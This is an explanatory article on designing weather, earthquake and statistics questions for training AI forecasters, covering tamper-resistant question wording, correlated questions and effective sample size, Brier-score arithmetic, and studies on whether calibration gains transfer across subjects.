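The simplest way to avoid tampering is to choose a reading that nobody has bet on. A developer can search the prediction markets for contracts that use the same station, but must repeat the search for every new batch of questions because the markets change their sources. For example, people began betting on readings from Le Bourget four days after the second spike at Charles de Gaulle.

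Insurance payouts can also depend on a thermometer. Hallali's firm certifies data at Charles de Gaulle for parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement crosses an agreed level, whether or not the customer has lost anything. These policies are private, so a developer can't find them by searching. Kalshi's weather and climate contracts are also on course for about $1.1 billion in trading a year, at least five times the level a year earlier, so readings with no money depending on them are becoming scarcer. Wildfire questions carry a more dangerous form of the same risk, because a bettor might change the event itself.

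### What each rule costs

| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Use five or more stations, or a gridded analysis | More data to collect, and an answer that matches no single thermometer |
| Take the median across stations | The answer ignores real local extremes, such as a storm over one suburb |
| Use the daily mean where possible | Most people care more about the high |
| Wait for quality-controlled final data | The reward arrives days or weeks later |
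| Name a fallback source | A longer question, and a small risk that someone disables the main source to force the switch |
| Void answers within 0.2°C of the threshold | About 14% of questions lost, if the threshold is at the forecast and typical errors are 1.1°C |
| Avoid readings with money on them | The best-known stations are off limits, and someone has to keep checking |

The delay matters most for live training. FutureWorld rewards its model the following evening, which leaves little time for quality control. Prediction markets also have to choose between settling quickly and waiting for final data. Polymarket's contract on the lowest temperature in Paris on May 26 could not settle as "yes" until the day's data was final, according to the copy on Struct, but its contract on the May 28 high could settle as soon as the next day's first reading appeared. A training system can get around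 the delay by storing each forecast and starting a new batch every day, so that rewards arrive daily after a two-week wait for the first answers.

The fallback source should be about as hard to tamper with as the main one. Otherwise, a person could unplug the well-protected stations and heat the poorly protected one. A fallback source also helps with ordinary failures, such as the cancellation of some US statistics in 2025.

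### Rewriting a weak question

The weak version is close to the contract that went wrong in Paris:

*Will the highest temperature in Paris be 22°C on June 14, 2027?*

It names no station or source, doesn't explain how to round, and depends on a one-degree band. A stronger version would be:

*Will the median of the highest temperatures on June 14, 2027 at Paris-Montsouris, Orly, Trappes, Melun and Villacoublay be above 24.3°C? Météo-France's daily climate data, as it stands at noon UTC on June 28, will settle the question, using Météo-France's definition of the day. If one or two stations have no value, use the median of the others. If three or more have none, use the median of ERA5's highest hourly temperatures at the grid points nearest the five stations. If the result is within 0.2°C of the threshold, the question is void. Forecasts close at noon UTC on June 13.*

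The list leaves out Charles de Gaulle and Le Bourget because Polymarket has used both. The developer would set the threshold from the forecast on the day the question is written, so that the odds are close to even. The fallback will sometimes give a different answer from the stations, because ERA5 can differ from a thermometer by a degree or so. Developers should rarely need the fallback.

The new question is much longer, but a developer has to write it only once. A template can fill in the date and the threshold each day, and the same wording works for any city with five suitable stations.

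## How large and how varied the training set can be

A developer can produce millions of insulated questions by changing the date and threshold in a template each day, but most of them would repeat one another. If a cold front reaches northern France six hours early, temperature forecasts will be wrong across the region, so a thousand questions about that day's temperatures there add little to the first few. Nearly all of the questions would also be about weather, which makes up only a small part of existing forecasting sets.

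### The raw supply

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration keeps daily weather records from more than 100,000 stations worldwide. About half have only ever reported rain and snow, and many have closed. If 10,000 still report a daily high temperature promptly, one question per station per day makes 3.65 million questions a year. Basing each question on the median of five neighbouring stations, to guard against tampering, cuts that to 730,000.

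National archives are much smaller. DBnomics' *Average temperature by day and by station for France* covers 62 stations from 2012 onwards, so one question per station per day would give 22,630 questions a year. The page counts 124 series, apparently because it lists each station once for each of two temperature units, so counting series would double the number of questions without adding any new readings. Gridded datasets inflate the count far more. ERA5 has about a million grid points, or roughly 380 million possible questions a year about daily highs, but neighbouring points nearly always give the same answer.

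Seismologists conventionally divide the world into 50 seismic regions. A developer could turn an earthquake catalogue into questions by asking every week whether each region will have an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, which gives 2,600 questions a year. The USGS average is 1,766 such earthquakes a year, or 0.68 per region per week. For a region with that average rate, the chance of at least one in a week is 1 − exp(−0.68), or 49%. Rates differ enormously between regions, so the developer would choose a magnitude for each one that keeps the chance near 50%.

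FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has more than 800,000 statistical series, although many are market prices or near-copies of one another. Even a few series can yield many questions if they have long histories. A dataset listed by AlphaNeural contains 12,838 multiple-choice questions made from 49 US economic and market series covering 1999 to 2026.

| Source | Assumption | Questions a year |
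|---|---|---|
| Daily high temperatures | 10,000 stations, one question each per day | 3,650,000 |
| Official statistics | 2,000 monthly series, with each question asked after the month ends | 24,000 |
| Earthquakes | 50 regions, one question each per week | 2,600 |
| Climate series, such as carbon dioxide and sea ice | 20 monthly series | 240 |

The total is about 3.7 million questions a year, and more than 99% of them are about temperature. The figures of 10,000 stations and 2,000 series are guesses, but the total would still be large if both were ten times too high. Mantic trained on about 10,000 questions, and FutureWorld's live system keeps roughly 117,000 a year.

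Questions from past years could multiply the supply for retrospective training, provided the model doesn't already know the answers. One way to check, used with the dataset on AlphaNeural, is to compare a model's accuracy across years, especially on 2026, which most models' training data doesn't reach. A sharp fall in accuracy after the model's training cutoff suggests that it was remembering the earlier answers.

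### What a thousand similar questions are worth

When a developer averages a forecaster's Brier score over *n* independent questions, good luck on some tends to cancel bad luck on others. The variance of the average, which measures how much luck moves it, is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one score.

Now suppose that every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the total includes *n* terms of σ², one for each question, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

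(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same variance. It works out as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Average correlation *ρ* | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

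With 1,000 stations on one day and an average correlation of 0.3, the developer has the equivalent of about three independent questions. Adding 9,000 stations at the same correlation changes that number very little. Even with a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small sample, the original 1,000 stations are equivalent to only 91 independent questions.

The same discount applies to questions about statistics. The 12,838 questions from 49 series average about 262 per series. If they fell on 262 separate dates, and scores for the same date had a correlation of 0.3, the 49 questions on each date would count as 49/(1 + 48 × 0.3) = 3.2 independent questions, and the whole set as about 830.

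Asking about the same reading in several ways also inflates the count. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that tests AI models on questions about the future. Its original rounds each contained 500 standard questions and 500 pairs of them. A forecaster gave up to eight forecasts for a standard question, one for each horizon from a week to ten years, and up to 32 for a pair, for a total of 11,250 forecasts a round, all based on the same 500 questions. Karger and colleagues write that pairing gives them access to millions of possible questions. These are useful for testing whether a model understands how events are related, but they don't add any events.

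### Which correlation counts

A second question adds less to the training set when its forecast errors, the parts of the outcomes that the forecaster didn't expect, are correlated with those of the first. Temperatures in Dallas and Fort Worth rise and fall together all year, mostly because both cities have the same seasons. A forecaster already knows the season, so this shared pattern doesn't reduce the value of a second question. But the two cities' forecast errors are also correlated, since one misjudged front affects both. Errors in Dallas and Buenos Aires should be almost unrelated.

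Turning temperatures into yes/no answers weakens the correlation between stations a little. If two stations' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, and each question's threshold is the forecast value, the two answers have a correlation of 0.33.

Errors are also more strongly correlated for a poor forecaster than for a good one. During a heatwave, a forecaster who knows only the base rate is wrong across half a continent, while one who predicted the heatwave makes smaller, more local errors about cloud, wind and the timing of fronts. Correlations are stronger at longer horizons too, because the unexpected part of next week's weather covers a larger area than the unexpected part of tomorrow's.

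A developer can greatly reduce the correlation between errors by choosing where and when to ask. The table shows several ways to use 1,000 questions, assuming that errors have a correlation of 0.3 between stations in the same region on the same day, and none between regions or between days at least a week apart.

| How the developer spends 1,000 questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1,000 stations in one region on one day | 3 |
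| 20 stations in each of 50 regions on one day | 149 |
| 20 stations in one region on 50 well-spaced days | 149 |
| 2 stations in each of 50 regions on 10 well-spaced days | 769 |
| 1 station in each of 50 regions on 20 well-spaced days | 1,000 |

Asking about different variables also makes the training set more varied, especially when the variables are unrelated. A weather front that lowers the temperature also changes the wind and pressure, so questions about all three at one station on one day overlap. Questions about earthquakes, sunspots and last month's births have almost nothing to do with the front.

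Correlation between questions matters within each training batch as well as across the whole training set. FutureWorld updates its model once a day on about 320 questions. If all of them were about temperatures in one region, an unexpectedly cold day would reward low forecasts hundreds of times over, and the model could learn to forecast too low everywhere. If they were spread over 100 regions, the 320 questions would provide about as much information as 190 independent ones.

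### The yearly supply after the discount

A rough estimate can treat the world's land as 100 regions about 1,200 km across, roughly the size of a large weather system. If each region has 100 of the 10,000 stations, and errors within a region have a correlation of 0.3, each region provides the equivalent of 3.26 independent questions a day, or 326 worldwide.

Forecast errors are correlated from one day to the next, since a forecaster who is too warm on Monday is often too warm on Tuesday. If that correlation is 0.3 and shrinks by the same factor with each further day, a long run of days is equivalent to 0.7/1.3, or 54%, as many independent days. The year's 3.65 million questions are then equivalent to 326 × 365 × 0.54, or about 64,000, independent questions.

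That figure depends heavily on assumptions that a developer would have to check against real forecast errors.

| Assumption | Independent questions a day | Independent questions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stations spread evenly over 100 regions, with no correlation between regions | 326 | 64,000 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.01 between regions | 77 | 15,000 |
| Stations bunched in 20 regions, with no correlation between regions | 66 | 13,000 |

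A small correlation between regions is quite likely. If the AI forecaster relies on one global weather model that runs half a degree too warm, its forecasts will share that bias in every region. The questions are just as likely to be bunched geographically, because rich countries run a large share of the world's weather stations.

The number of stations matters much less than the number of regions. Ten stations in each of the 100 regions would be worth 83% as much as a hundred in each, so a developer can leave out most stations and keep the ones with the best records. For the same reason, replacing 10,000 single stations with 2,000 five-station medians, at the same correlation, lowers the year's total only from 64,000 to 59,000.

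Earthquake questions need a smaller discount for correlation, since they are linked mainly by aftershocks that continue in one region from week to week. The 2,600 a year might count as 2,000 or more independent questions. Questions about statistics need a larger discount. If the 2,000 monthly series come in 50 groups of 40, such as the regional breakdowns of a single jobs report, and errors in each group have a correlation of 0.3, then 24,000 questions count as about 1,900 independent ones.

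The discounted supply is therefore between 17,000 and 70,000 questions a year. That compares well with the sets developers have used so far, especially since those sets also contain correlated questions. But at least three-quarters of the questions in the discounted supply are still about temperature.

### How many questions a set needs

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch point out that it takes many questions to tell a correct 70% forecast from a mistaken 60% one. The number needed follows from the Brier score.

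Suppose an event has a 70% chance. If it happens, the 60% forecast scores 0.16 and the 70% forecast scores 0.09, so the better forecaster is ahead by 0.07. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.36 and 0.49, and the better forecaster is behind by 0.13. On average the better forecaster gains

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The gain on a single question is either 0.07 or −0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.092. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092/√n. The expected gain equals two standard errors when *n* is about 340.

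The general formula for a true probability *p* and a forecast that is wrong by *e* is

n = 16p(1 − p)/e².

Halving the error therefore requires four times as many questions. The last two columns show how long it would take to collect them from 1,000 stations a day, if the days were independent.

| Error in the worse forecast, true chance 70% | Independent questions | Days needed at *ρ* = 0.3 | Days needed at *ρ* = 0.01 |
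|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 340 | 101 | 4 |
| 5 points | 1,340 | 404 | 15 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 2,526 | 92 |

A developer should treat 340 questions as a minimum. With that many, the better forecaster gets the better score about 98% of the time, but its measured lead is less than two standard errors half the time. The developer needs about 660 questions for an 80% chance of a lead of at least two standard errors.

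The calculation also assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions, so the same chance outcomes affect both scores. If they answered different questions, each would need about 1,700. Karger and colleagues compare models on shared questions for this reason. They note that their tests treat every question as independent, which could make small differences look more certain than they are. They expect the effect to be minor because their questions come from many subjects and sources, but that reason would not apply to a set made mostly of thermometer readings.

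Real comparisons often fall below these numbers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a 2026 contest in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. The scores were close, and Metaculus says noise could account for any differences. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has caught up with expert forecasters, describes a study that compared an AI with market prices on 64 questions. The study's researchers said 64 questions were too few to tell the two apart.

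Training is noisy in the same way, so the formula gives a rough idea of how large a set should be. Five subjects with five levels of probability in each make 25 combinations. Correcting a ten-point error separately in each combination would take about 25 × 340 = 8,500 independent questions, and correcting a five-point error would take about 34,000. A model that generalizes across combinations needs fewer, but a set of 10,000 correlated temperature questions could easily be too small.

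Questions that ask for a number get more information from each reading than yes/no questions do. The answer to a yes/no question at even odds carries about 64% as much information as the reading itself about whether a model's forecasts run too warm. Asking about ten thresholds recovers some of the rest, but it takes ten overlapping questions. A developer can instead ask once for a range. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. The best model's ranges contained it 79.1% of the time, and the models did worse on very large numbers. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their score, a proper scoring rule that penalises both wide ranges and misses, as a training reward.

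### How much natural science existing sets contain

A developer might hope to avoid writing new questions by picking the insulated ones out of existing sets. There aren't many to pick.

| Set | Questions | Closest category | Number in it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 1,499 | Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather | 84 | 5.6% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 1,000 | Science, health and environment | 70 | 7.0% |
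| Karger and colleagues | 5,876 | Environment and energy | 104 | 1.8% |

The categories are only a rough guide to whether a question is insulated. The 84 weather questions in the FutureSearch set include one about solar flares, which passes the screen easily, and one about whether NOAA will describe the 2025 hurricane season as above normal, which depends on what the agency's staff decide to publish. The category containing the 70 QuantSightBench questions also covers health, where people can change many outcomes.

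Much of the shortage exists because questions are often generated from news articles, and journalists write about hurricanes but seldom about tomorrow's pressure reading at an airport. Bosse and colleagues started from 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large companies. AI agents turned these into 14,073 questions, and filters reduced them to 1,499. Qin and Andriushchenko also generated questions from news articles on the web. They adapted the method in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, for which Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a training set called OpenForesight from daily news.

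At FutureSearch's rate of 5.6%, a developer would have to generate about 178,000 finished questions to collect 10,000 about weather. Writing the questions directly from the weather archive takes far less work.

#### What ForecastBench's data series measure

ForecastBench looks more promising at first because it generates many of its questions from public datasets using templates. Of the 5,876 questions in its original bank after invalid ones were removed, 3,150 came from ACLED, a database of wars and protests, while only 166 came from FRED and 52 from DBnomics.

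The published DBnomics examples all ask about the daily average temperature at French weather stations, such as Abbeville and Lille airport, and Karger and colleagues classify all 52 DBnomics questions as environment questions. So the dataset questions about the natural world were probably all about temperatures in France.

All 166 FRED questions fall under economics and business. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives an example from September 2025 that asks whether the Cleveland Federal Reserve's estimate of inflation over the next 30 years will have risen a year later. That estimate depends on what investors expect, which a widely read forecast could change, so the question fails the screen. Questions on other FRED series could pass if the developer waited for the month to end before asking them.

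The benchmark now uses 500 questions a round, half from forecasting sites and half from datasets. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reports that the dataset half still came from the same five sources in August, and that the organisers plan to update these questions in autumn 2026.

The original design takes equal numbers of questions from each source. If that still holds, about 50 questions in every round, or 10%, are about French temperatures. If the correlation between them is 0.3, those 50 give about as much information as three independent questions. The 33 rounds that Dominus analysed would then give the equivalent of about 105 independent questions at any given horizon, which isn't enough to tell a 60% forecast from a correct 70% one.

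### Are recurring questions correlated or trivial?

Bosse and colleagues object to building question sets from data that agencies publish on a schedule, naming weather and stocks as examples. They say this produces "highly correlated or relatively trivial questions". If they are right, most of the questions described above are of little use for training.

The point about correlation applies to the French stations, and the problem can be worse than the formula suggests. Each question, built from a ForecastBench template, is whether a station will be warmer on a later date than on the day the forecast is due. All 50 questions share both dates, so if the first day is unusually hot across France, almost all of them resolve as "no".

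Sets made from news can also contain many questions whose answers depend on the same events. Four of the published examples from the FutureSearch weather group ask about the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season: the number of named storms, the number of major hurricanes, the season's total storm energy and NOAA's description of the season. A few strong storms could determine the answers to all four.

Bosse and colleagues tested for repetition by having an AI model rate pairs of questions on the same topic from 1 (completely different) to 4 (duplicates). The average was 1.32 overall and 1.60 for weather, which only questions about Iran's nuclear programme and the COP30 climate talks exceeded. These ratings measure whether two questions mention the same things, not whether their answers are correlated. Questions about tomorrow's high temperature in Perth and in Oslo would have almost identical wording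 but almost independent answers. Questions about a jobs report and a national park could look unrelated, but a government shutdown could affect both answers.

Whether a question is trivial depends on how the developer writes the template. One ForecastBench question was whether Abbeville would be warmer on January 17, 2025 than on July 21, 2024. January days there are typically about 13°C colder, so the chance was below 1%. The same template also produced a version for July 28, which was a real forecasting problem. Setting each threshold at the expected value, instead of comparing two dates, removes the trivial cases.

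Brier scores from the first ForecastBench round also count against the idea that dataset questions are easy.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Questions from forecasting sites |
|---|---|---|
| Expert forecasters (median) | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Members of the public (median) | 0.167 | 0.048 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best AI model | 0.155 | 0.067 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 | 0.165 |

Experts' and the public's scores differed by 0.032 on the dataset questions. They didn't differ on the questions from forecasting sites, partly because everybody could see the crowd's forecast. The two results are hard to compare, because many of the site questions were still open and the benchmark scored those against the crowd's forecast. Only about a fifth of the dataset questions concerned temperature, so the gap might come from the other questions.

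Questions that people write about one-off events can be trivial too. Dominus found that half the ForecastBench questions from forecasting sites had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. FutureSearch hired experts to check 149 of its own questions, and they set aside 17% as trivial or uninteresting. FutureSearch also noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will act within three months almost always resolve as "no".

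Another part of the objection, that for some questions research can't do much better than finding an existing number, is harder to answer. Bosse and colleagues told their question-writing model to avoid such questions. Their example is whether a magnitude 7 earthquake will strike by the end of the year, which a forecaster answers from the base rate. Tomorrow's temperature in Dallas is similar, because a model that can search the web will find an official forecast and only has to turn it into a probability. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human experts, says in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that nobody would hire its team to predict a city's temperature next month, because weather models do that.

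FutureSearch mainly aims to test forecasters, and a test that rewards looking things up is a poor one. Training is different because models need to learn to look up a good forecast and judge how far to trust it. Karger and colleagues' results suggest that models in 2024 were not especially good with recurring data. But a training set made only of questions that can be answered by looking up a forecast will contain few problems in which the evidence conflicts or somebody's motives matter. By contrast, FutureSearch says that very few of the 1,417 questions in its later set, which are mostly about geopolitics, regulation and economics, can be forecast well by extending a trend.

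Good Judgment also notes that AI developers now know where ForecastBench's dataset questions come from and can train for them. Anyone who trains on public series should therefore test on regions, variables and dates outside the training set. Otherwise a model could look like a better forecaster just because it had learned the climate of 62 French towns.

### Why reweighting can't supply missing subjects

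When a training set has the wrong mix of subjects, developers usually correct it by giving some questions more weight. Each question's weight is its subject's share of the mix the developer wants, divided by that subject's share of the set. If elections should be 20% of the mix but are 5% of the set, each election question has a weight of four.

Dominus used this method to check whether human experts had an unfair advantage on ForecastBench. The experts had answered 57 resolved questions from forecasting sites, while some AI systems had answered up to 3,076. Dominus grouped the questions by how far the market price was from 50% and, because no group was empty, could reweight the groups so that the mixes matched. The experts' average lead over the market price changed only slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

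An insulated set contains no election questions. Reweighting can't correct for this, because it would mean dividing by the share of election questions, which is zero. Giving temperature questions more weight provides no evidence about how voters behave. The gap is large. In the FutureSearch set, ten of the twelve topics are about things that people decide, such as regulation, court cases, diplomacy and sport, and these topics make up 83% of the questions.

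Weighting up a category that is small but not empty reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a developer weighted the 84 weather questions in the FutureSearch set up to half of the total, so that each counted about nine times as much as before. For two groups weighted equally, the effective sample size is 4*ns*(1 − s), where *s* is the smaller group's share. With *n* = 1,499 and *s* = 0.056, that is about 317. The other 1,182 questions' worth of information is lost because so much now depends on chance in 84 outcomes. Any correlation among those outcomes would lower the figure further.

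Questions about periods that have ended, but whose figures are not yet published, can fill part of the gap. One FutureSearch question, written around the start of October 2025, was whether coal would provide at least 16% of US electricity that month. If the developer asked it in November, before the figure came out, it would be insulated from the forecast. The same change works for questions about trade, crime, car sales and hospital admissions, which add human behaviour to the training set.

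Training on questions whose outcomes are fixed but still unknown works only where the public learns the answer some time after the event. Parliamentary votes and court rulings become public almost at once, which leaves almost no time to ask such questions about them. To include them, a developer would have to use resolved questions and risk later information leaking into training, or use live questions and accept that forecasts may have some influence on the outcomes.

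## What the questions teach, and whether it carries over

People mostly want AI forecasts of elections, wars, court rulings and markets, and a set of insulated questions contains almost none of these. Mantic, for example, trained its model to forecast politics, technology, business and economic policy because, as Thinking Machines explains, those subjects often lack the data that ordinary statistical forecasting needs. A developer who trains only on insulated questions is assuming that the skills will carry over to the subjects people want forecast.

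### Skills the questions exercise

| Skill | Question that uses it | Practice in an insulated set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a base rate | Will a magnitude 7 earthquake strike in the next 30 days? | A lot |
| Separating trend, season and noise | Will July's carbon dioxide level pass 432.5 ppm? | A lot |
| Weighing sources that disagree | Will Chicago reach 90°F tomorrow, if two weather models differ by 4°F? | A lot |
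| Stating the right amount of uncertainty | Any of the above | A lot |
| Estimating what people have already done | Did coal supply at least 16% of last month's electricity? | Some |
| Knowing how institutions behave | Will the court rule before its summer break? | Little, apart from how agencies delay and revise their figures |
| Judging a source's motives | Will the product launch in June, as the chief executive promises? | None |
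| Reading intentions | Will the prime minister call an early election? | None |
| Following negotiations | Will the two sides sign a ceasefire by Friday? | None |

The habits in the first four rows are useful in politics too, but the numbers aren't. A model that has learned to start with a base rate still needs to know how often governments fall or companies miss their deadlines, which it can't learn from temperature questions.

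Practice with base rates is useful. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed language models a series of flips from biased coins. The models changed their estimates roughly as required by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Their errors came mainly from poor starting estimates.

Starting estimates about the weather can be poor too. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked models for the average July temperature at 15,395 places on land, without letting them look anything up. Most models had a typical error of 3 to 6°C. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 3.5°C overall and 1.9°C for places below 500 metres. Its estimate of the average warming since the mid-20th century was also nearly right (0.96°C against 1.05°C), but its map of where the warming happened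 was almost unrelated to the real one.

Suppose a model's estimate of a town's average July temperature is 2°C too high, and that the temperature typically varies by 4°C from day to day. The model will then give a 69% chance that a July day will be warmer than the true average, when the chance is 50%. This error adds about 0.04 to its Brier score on average. Training could correct it, but so could looking up the weather station's records. A model with web access may mostly learn to look things up when trained on such questions.

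### What a model can add to a weather forecast

Prediction markets show how much a language model could improve on copying an official forecast. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, by Alexander Crosier, compares prices on Kalshi with six public forecasts over 7,590 city-days in seven US cities. It uses root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

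An hour after trading opened on the day before, the market's error was 2.44°F. The best public forecast, the National Blend of Models, which combines many weather models, had an error of 2.70°F. The market's error was about 10% lower, and it kept a similar lead until the next morning. Its lead was largest in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York in winter, when forecasters have to time the arrival of cold fronts. It had no clear lead in Miami, where the weather changes little from day to day.

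Most of the market's advantage came from information that anyone could have used. Crosier built a weighted average of the six public forecasts, choosing the weights from past days only, and the market's lead over it was 3.1%. A language model that learned to weight public forecasts well could close about two-thirds of the gap. Adjusting the forecasts by intuition might make them worse, since the official US forecast, which human forecasters edit, had an error of 2.83°F, larger than the automated blend's.

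#### How the threshold decides what the model learns

The threshold in a question determines whether training rewards more than copying. Let *s* be the typical distance between the day's high and the threshold, and let *σ* be the forecaster's typical error. If both follow a bell curve and the forecaster reports honest probabilities, its expected Brier score is

1/4 − arcsin(1 − σ²/s²) / 2π.

The table applies this to Crosier's errors, assuming that daily highs typically differ from the station's normal for the date by 8°F. The 2.52°F in the third row is the error that the market's 3.1% lead implies.

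| Forecaster | Typical error | Brier score, threshold at the normal high | Brier score, threshold at the National Blend's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the normal high | 8°F | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Copies the National Blend | 2.70°F | 0.077 | 0.250 |
| Weights all the public forecasts | 2.52°F | 0.071 | 0.229 |
| Matches the market | 2.44°F | 0.069 | 0.221 |

When the threshold is the normal high, a forecaster that copies the Blend gets 96% of the market's improvement. When the threshold is the Blend's own forecast, copying earns nothing, and a forecaster is rewarded only for knowing something the Blend missed.

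Under the second design, even the market's probabilities would usually fall between about 30% and 70%, so the model would get little practice with events that are nearly certain or very unlikely. A developer should use both kinds of threshold. The developer should also block prediction-market sites during training, or the model can copy the market's probabilities instead of making its own forecasts.

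### Calibration and discrimination

A better Brier score can come from two quite different improvements, and they don't carry over equally well. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Suppose it rains on 40 of 100 days. A forecaster sorts the days into 40 that look wet and 60 that look dry. It rains on 28 of the wet-looking days (70%) and 12 of the dry-looking days (20%).

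Uncertainty depends only on the weather, and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Discrimination measures how far the two groups differ from the overall rate of 40%:

0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.06.

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened in each group. If the forecaster gives 100% to the days that look wet and 0% to the rest, it is

0.4 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.06.

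| Forecaster | Forecast on the 40 days | Forecast on the 60 days | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sorts the days, overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Sorts the days, well calibrated | 70% | 20% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The top two forecasters have the same score for opposite reasons. The overconfident one can reach 0.18 just by learning to say 70% instead of 100% and 20% instead of 0%. The one who always gives the base rate would have to learn something about rain to reach that score.

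### Does either carry over to a new subject?

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether training carries over. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, covers three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants go with which human traits. Each question lists up to 16 earlier experimental results and asks how likely a new hypothesis is to be true. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on 32,000 questions from each of two areas and tested it on 2,000 from the third.

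| Area left out of training | Brier score, untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Share of the Brier gain kept | Share of the calibration gain kept | Share of the discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 70% | 86% | 10% |
| Genes that cells depend on | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 46% | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 26% | 58% | −7% |

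The model kept more than half of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. The 10% figure is within the range that chance would produce. Although the model kept 70% of the gain, it still did worse than a constant answer of 50% in two of the three areas.

Even the calibration result may not hold elsewhere. Igoe and colleagues balanced every area so that half the hypotheses were true, and they point out that this may explain the transfer. The untrained model's probabilities were usually too low, and training on any two areas would teach it that about half the answers are "yes", which was also true of the third.

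Insulated questions with thresholds at the expected value resolve "yes" about half the time, but political questions don't, so a forecaster trained on the insulated ones may learn to stay near 50%. If only 20% of a set of political questions resolve "yes", that forecaster gets a Brier score of about 0.25, while one who always says 20% gets 0.16 (lower is better). A developer can reduce this risk by choosing thresholds that give a wide range of odds, such as 5% to 95%.

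A simpler method can also improve calibration. Igoe and colleagues adjusted the untrained model's probabilities with a two-parameter formula fitted to 1,000 answered questions from the same area. This brought the average Brier score to 0.232, which is better than the 0.262 reached by training on 64,000 questions from the other two areas.

#### From news to exam questions

Chandak and colleagues tested transfer to less similar tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on the 52,183 news questions in OpenForesight plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. Its calibration improved on all three non-forecasting benchmarks they tested: short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and exam questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro).

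This is encouraging, but OpenForesight covers politics, sport, crime and business, so it is far more varied than an insulated set. Its questions also ask for an answer and a confidence in that answer, as the benchmarks do. Much less carried over when the type of question changed. Chandak and colleagues trained one version of the model on 20,000 yes/no questions and another on 20,000 open-ended ones, such as who will become prime minister. On open-ended questions, where higher scores are better and a forecaster with no confidence gets 0, open-ended training raised the score from −0.009 to 0.086, while yes/no training raised it only to 0.004. Open-ended training on its own didn't improve the model's yes/no forecasts either.

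Insulated questions are nearly all yes/no or numerical, so a model trained on them might not improve at open-ended questions, even ones about the weather. Xu et al. (2026) note in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that nobody has tested whether OpenForecaster's gains carry over to tournaments against expert forecasters.

#### Confidence in the model's own answers

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained two models to state their confidence in their answers. For each training question, they sampled several answers from the model and measured how often the most common one appeared. They used the model's actual accuracy to convert this frequency into a confidence level, then trained the model to state that level.

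The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three subjects together. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Test questions | In the training mix? | Discrimination, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
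|---|---|---|---|
| Academic exams | Yes | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| School mathematics | Yes | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Medicine | No | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| Law | No | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

The gains were much smaller in new subjects, and calibration got worse on common misconceptions. Discrimination improved a little everywhere, unlike in the biology experiment. This is likely because a model can judge its own answers in any subject by how consistently it would give them, though that doesn't help it judge whether a ceasefire will hold.

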